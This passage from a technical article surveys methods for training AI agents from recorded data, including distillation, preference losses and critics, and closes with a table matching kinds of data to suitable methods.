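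These pipelines still use copying. DeepSeek R1 went through reinforcement learning, then filtered cloning, then more reinforcement learning. Lambert also describes a newer recipe in which developers train a separate specialist for each field and combine them into one student through on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes this method, in which the student writes its own attempts and a teacher model grades every token. The student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes, but the teacher must be able to assign probabilities to the student's text, so a log of human work cannot serve as the teacher.

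Methods for learning from old data also matter in online training. Large systems generate attempts and update the model on separate processors, so the attempts often come from a slightly older version of the model. Lambert notes that exact importance weights become unreliable on long outputs in online training too.

The cost of environments affects smaller projects more directly. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* puts building practice environments, designing tasks and verifying success at scale first among its four core problems. *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning*, from Amazon Web Services AI Labs, reports significant gains from relatively little training data in tests with personal assistants and agents that look up documents. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026), which Amazon published in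 November, gives five lessons on how to learn more from every training run.

### Matching the method to the data

The table starts from what a developer has. Filtered cloning is the baseline in every row where the outcomes are known.

| Data and access | Method to try | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful recordings of a much stronger agent | Cloning | The student must be able to reproduce the teacher's behaviour |
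| The same, with a student that still makes many errors | Cloning plus a preference loss against the student's own alternatives | Harmful where the student's alternative is better than the recorded action |
| Successes and failures at the same tasks, with reliable labels | Preference pairs ordered by outcome, or failures with a fading weight | Keep a cloning loss and watch the probability of good actions |
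| Many failures and few successes | Masking of harmful steps, or new instructions that fit what the agent achieved | Depends on the accuracy of the judging model |
| Mixed recordings in which similar situations recur | A critic for whole steps | The critic must recognise what an action does |
| Reference solutions that are available only during training | A critic that sees the solution | May reward lucky guesses |
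| Logs of human work with one attempt per task | Filtered cloning, then a critic if there is enough data | Chance and unrecorded information can distort the outcomes |
| Single messages from a system that is still available | PolicyLift | Chooses between strategies, not between wordings |
| Almost no successes and only a final outcome | Better demonstrations or rewards for individual steps | The outcomes may not reveal which steps were wrong |
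| Safe but slow or expensive trials | Repeated rounds of recording and offline training | Needs new tasks and a test before each release |
| A fast, realistic simulator with automatic checks | Cloning, then online reinforcement learning | The clone must still try a variety of useful actions |
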